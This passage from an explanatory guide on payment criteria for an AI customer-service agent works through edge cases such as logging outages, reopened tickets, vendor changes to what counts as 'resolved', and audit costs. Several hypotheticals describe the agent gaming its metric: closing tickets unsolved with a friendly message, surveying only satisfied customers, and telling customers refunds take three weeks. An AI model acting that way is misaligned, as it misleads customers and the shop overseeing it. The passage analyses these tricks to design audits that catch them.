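**A two-day logging outage.** A server fault erases the message log for 10 and 11 June. About 133 tickets arrived on those days, so about 13 will be in the sample. Counting all of the sampled ones as failures would lower an 87% score by about six points and cost the supplier $2,900. Under clause 6, the auditor can confirm refunds from the payment processor's records. If the agent gave advice, such as on shoe sizes, and the email provider has no copy, the auditor draws another ticket. The shop can't rerun tickets lost to an outage, as Devanathan and colleagues could with their simulated ones, because its customers are real.

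The auditor has to apply this rule before judging whether a ticket succeeded. Kansas City's staff should have excluded all grass-mowing cases from their May 2014 figures but excluded only the late ones, which raised the city's on-time rate by five percentage points. The fallback still fails if the outage days were unusual. For example, if the same fault damaged customers' orders, the auditor would replace difficult tickets with easier ones from quieter days.

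**A ticket reopened after the cut-off.** A customer receives a replacement kettle and the agent closes the ticket on 12 June. The new kettle breaks on 3 July, 21 days later. Under clause 4, the June ticket stays resolved and the customer's message becomes a July ticket. Intercom's Fin has no such cut-off. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period. This favors the buyer, but the seller can never be sure an old bill is final.

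The agent might exploit the 14 days by telling customers that refunds take three weeks. Clause 1 prevents this, because the refund must appear in the records within seven days. But bad advice that takes longer than 14 days to cause trouble will often still count as a success. If many customers return in the third week, the shop should ask for a longer window in its next contract.

**Tickets closed unsolved.** The agent solves 1,440 problems and closes another 300 tickets with a friendly message but no solution. The ticket system shows 87% closed. Clause 1 counts those 300 tickets as failures, and the audit in clause 5 will find about 30 of them. The expected score is 72%, which usually earns no performance fee. If the agent closes only 20 tickets this way, the score falls by one point, which is less than half the audit's usual random error. The supplier loses $500 on average, but the shop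 probably won't notice the unsolved tickets.

**Surveys sent only to satisfied customers.** The agent surveys only customers who have thanked it, and 97% say they are happy. This doesn't affect the fee because clause 2 excludes surveys. Meriton, an Australian company, used a similar trick on TripAdvisor. It added letters to the email addresses of guests who seemed likely to complain, so that TripAdvisor's review requests never reached them, according to *Court finds Meriton misled and deceived consumers on TripAdvisor*, a statement from the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator. The company had to pay $3 million, according to the ACCC's *Meriton to pay $3 million for misleading consumers on TripAdvisor*.

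If the shop's auditor needs to contact customers, the auditor should take their addresses from the order records as they stood before the agent handled the ticket. Changing those addresses would trigger clause 8. The criterion still has two weaknesses, since it does not measure whether the agent was rude and does not stop a manager from renewing the contract because of the 97%.

**A software update that redefines "closed".** Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) describes a real example. Until 18 May 2026, the company's automated resolution rate counted only "verified" resolutions, which had signals confirming a satisfactory outcome. It then added "contained" resolutions, which the agent had handled without human involvement but without that confirmation. If 50 of 100 conversations were verified and 20 were contained, the rate would rise from 50% to 70%. Zendesk continued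 to bill only for verified resolutions, but it converted up to two years of past conversations to the new categories.

Clauses 1 and 2 protect the shop because neither depends on the software's labels. The shop also needs its own daily copy of the ticket list, or an update could change June's records. Clause 3 is still weak because the list from which the auditor draws would change if the update started merging several messages from one customer into one ticket. Chicago's auditors found that departments disagreed about how to record duplicates, and the reviewer would likewise have to decide what counts as one ticket. Defining a ticket by customer, order and problem would leave less to decide.

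### What the full version costs

Suppose writing the clauses takes 20 hours at $150 an hour. That is $3,000, or $250 a month over a year. With the $2,000 monthly audit, the criterion costs $2,250 a month, more than a third of the $6,000 fee that an agent earns at 87%.

The comparison with the shop's possible loss is more favourable. Without the audit, an agent that closed 300 unsolved tickets would collect that $6,000. If each of those customers then spent $30 less, the shop would lose another $9,000. The full criterion is worth its cost if it prevents such a month at least once every seven months or so.

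In a long contract, the shop can reduce the cost of audits by sampling fewer tickets each month. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide to acceptance testing, points out that the amount of testing depends on the required performance and the risk each side will accept. An audit of 50 tickets costs $500 and has about twice the random error of an audit of 200, but much of that error cancels over 12 months. The year's total fee would typically be off by about 11%, compared with 5% for monthly audits of 200 tickets, and the shop would save $18,000 in auditor's fees.

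### When a shorter criterion is enough

For a one-week trial with 40 tickets and a $200 fee, three sentences are enough: "The shop's manager will check all 40 tickets against the order and payment records. The supplier earns the fee if at least 34 customers received what the shop's policy required. The manager's decision is final."

Reading every ticket removes sampling error and takes about ten hours. The manager has a small conflict of interest, but the supplier risks only $200 and can refuse further work. If a log goes missing, the two sides can talk about it. Anthropic similarly suggests that a team starting to test an agent needs only 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures.

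Anthropic also considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can test this by having two employees separately judge the same ten old tickets. If they disagree about three of them, the policy needs clearer wording before any payment depends on it.

The short version is no longer enough when the fee grows, when nobody can read every ticket, or when the agent can alter the records the manager relies on. It would also be risky if the supplier used the manager's verdicts to train its next agent, because training would reinforce any habit that regularly fooled the manager.
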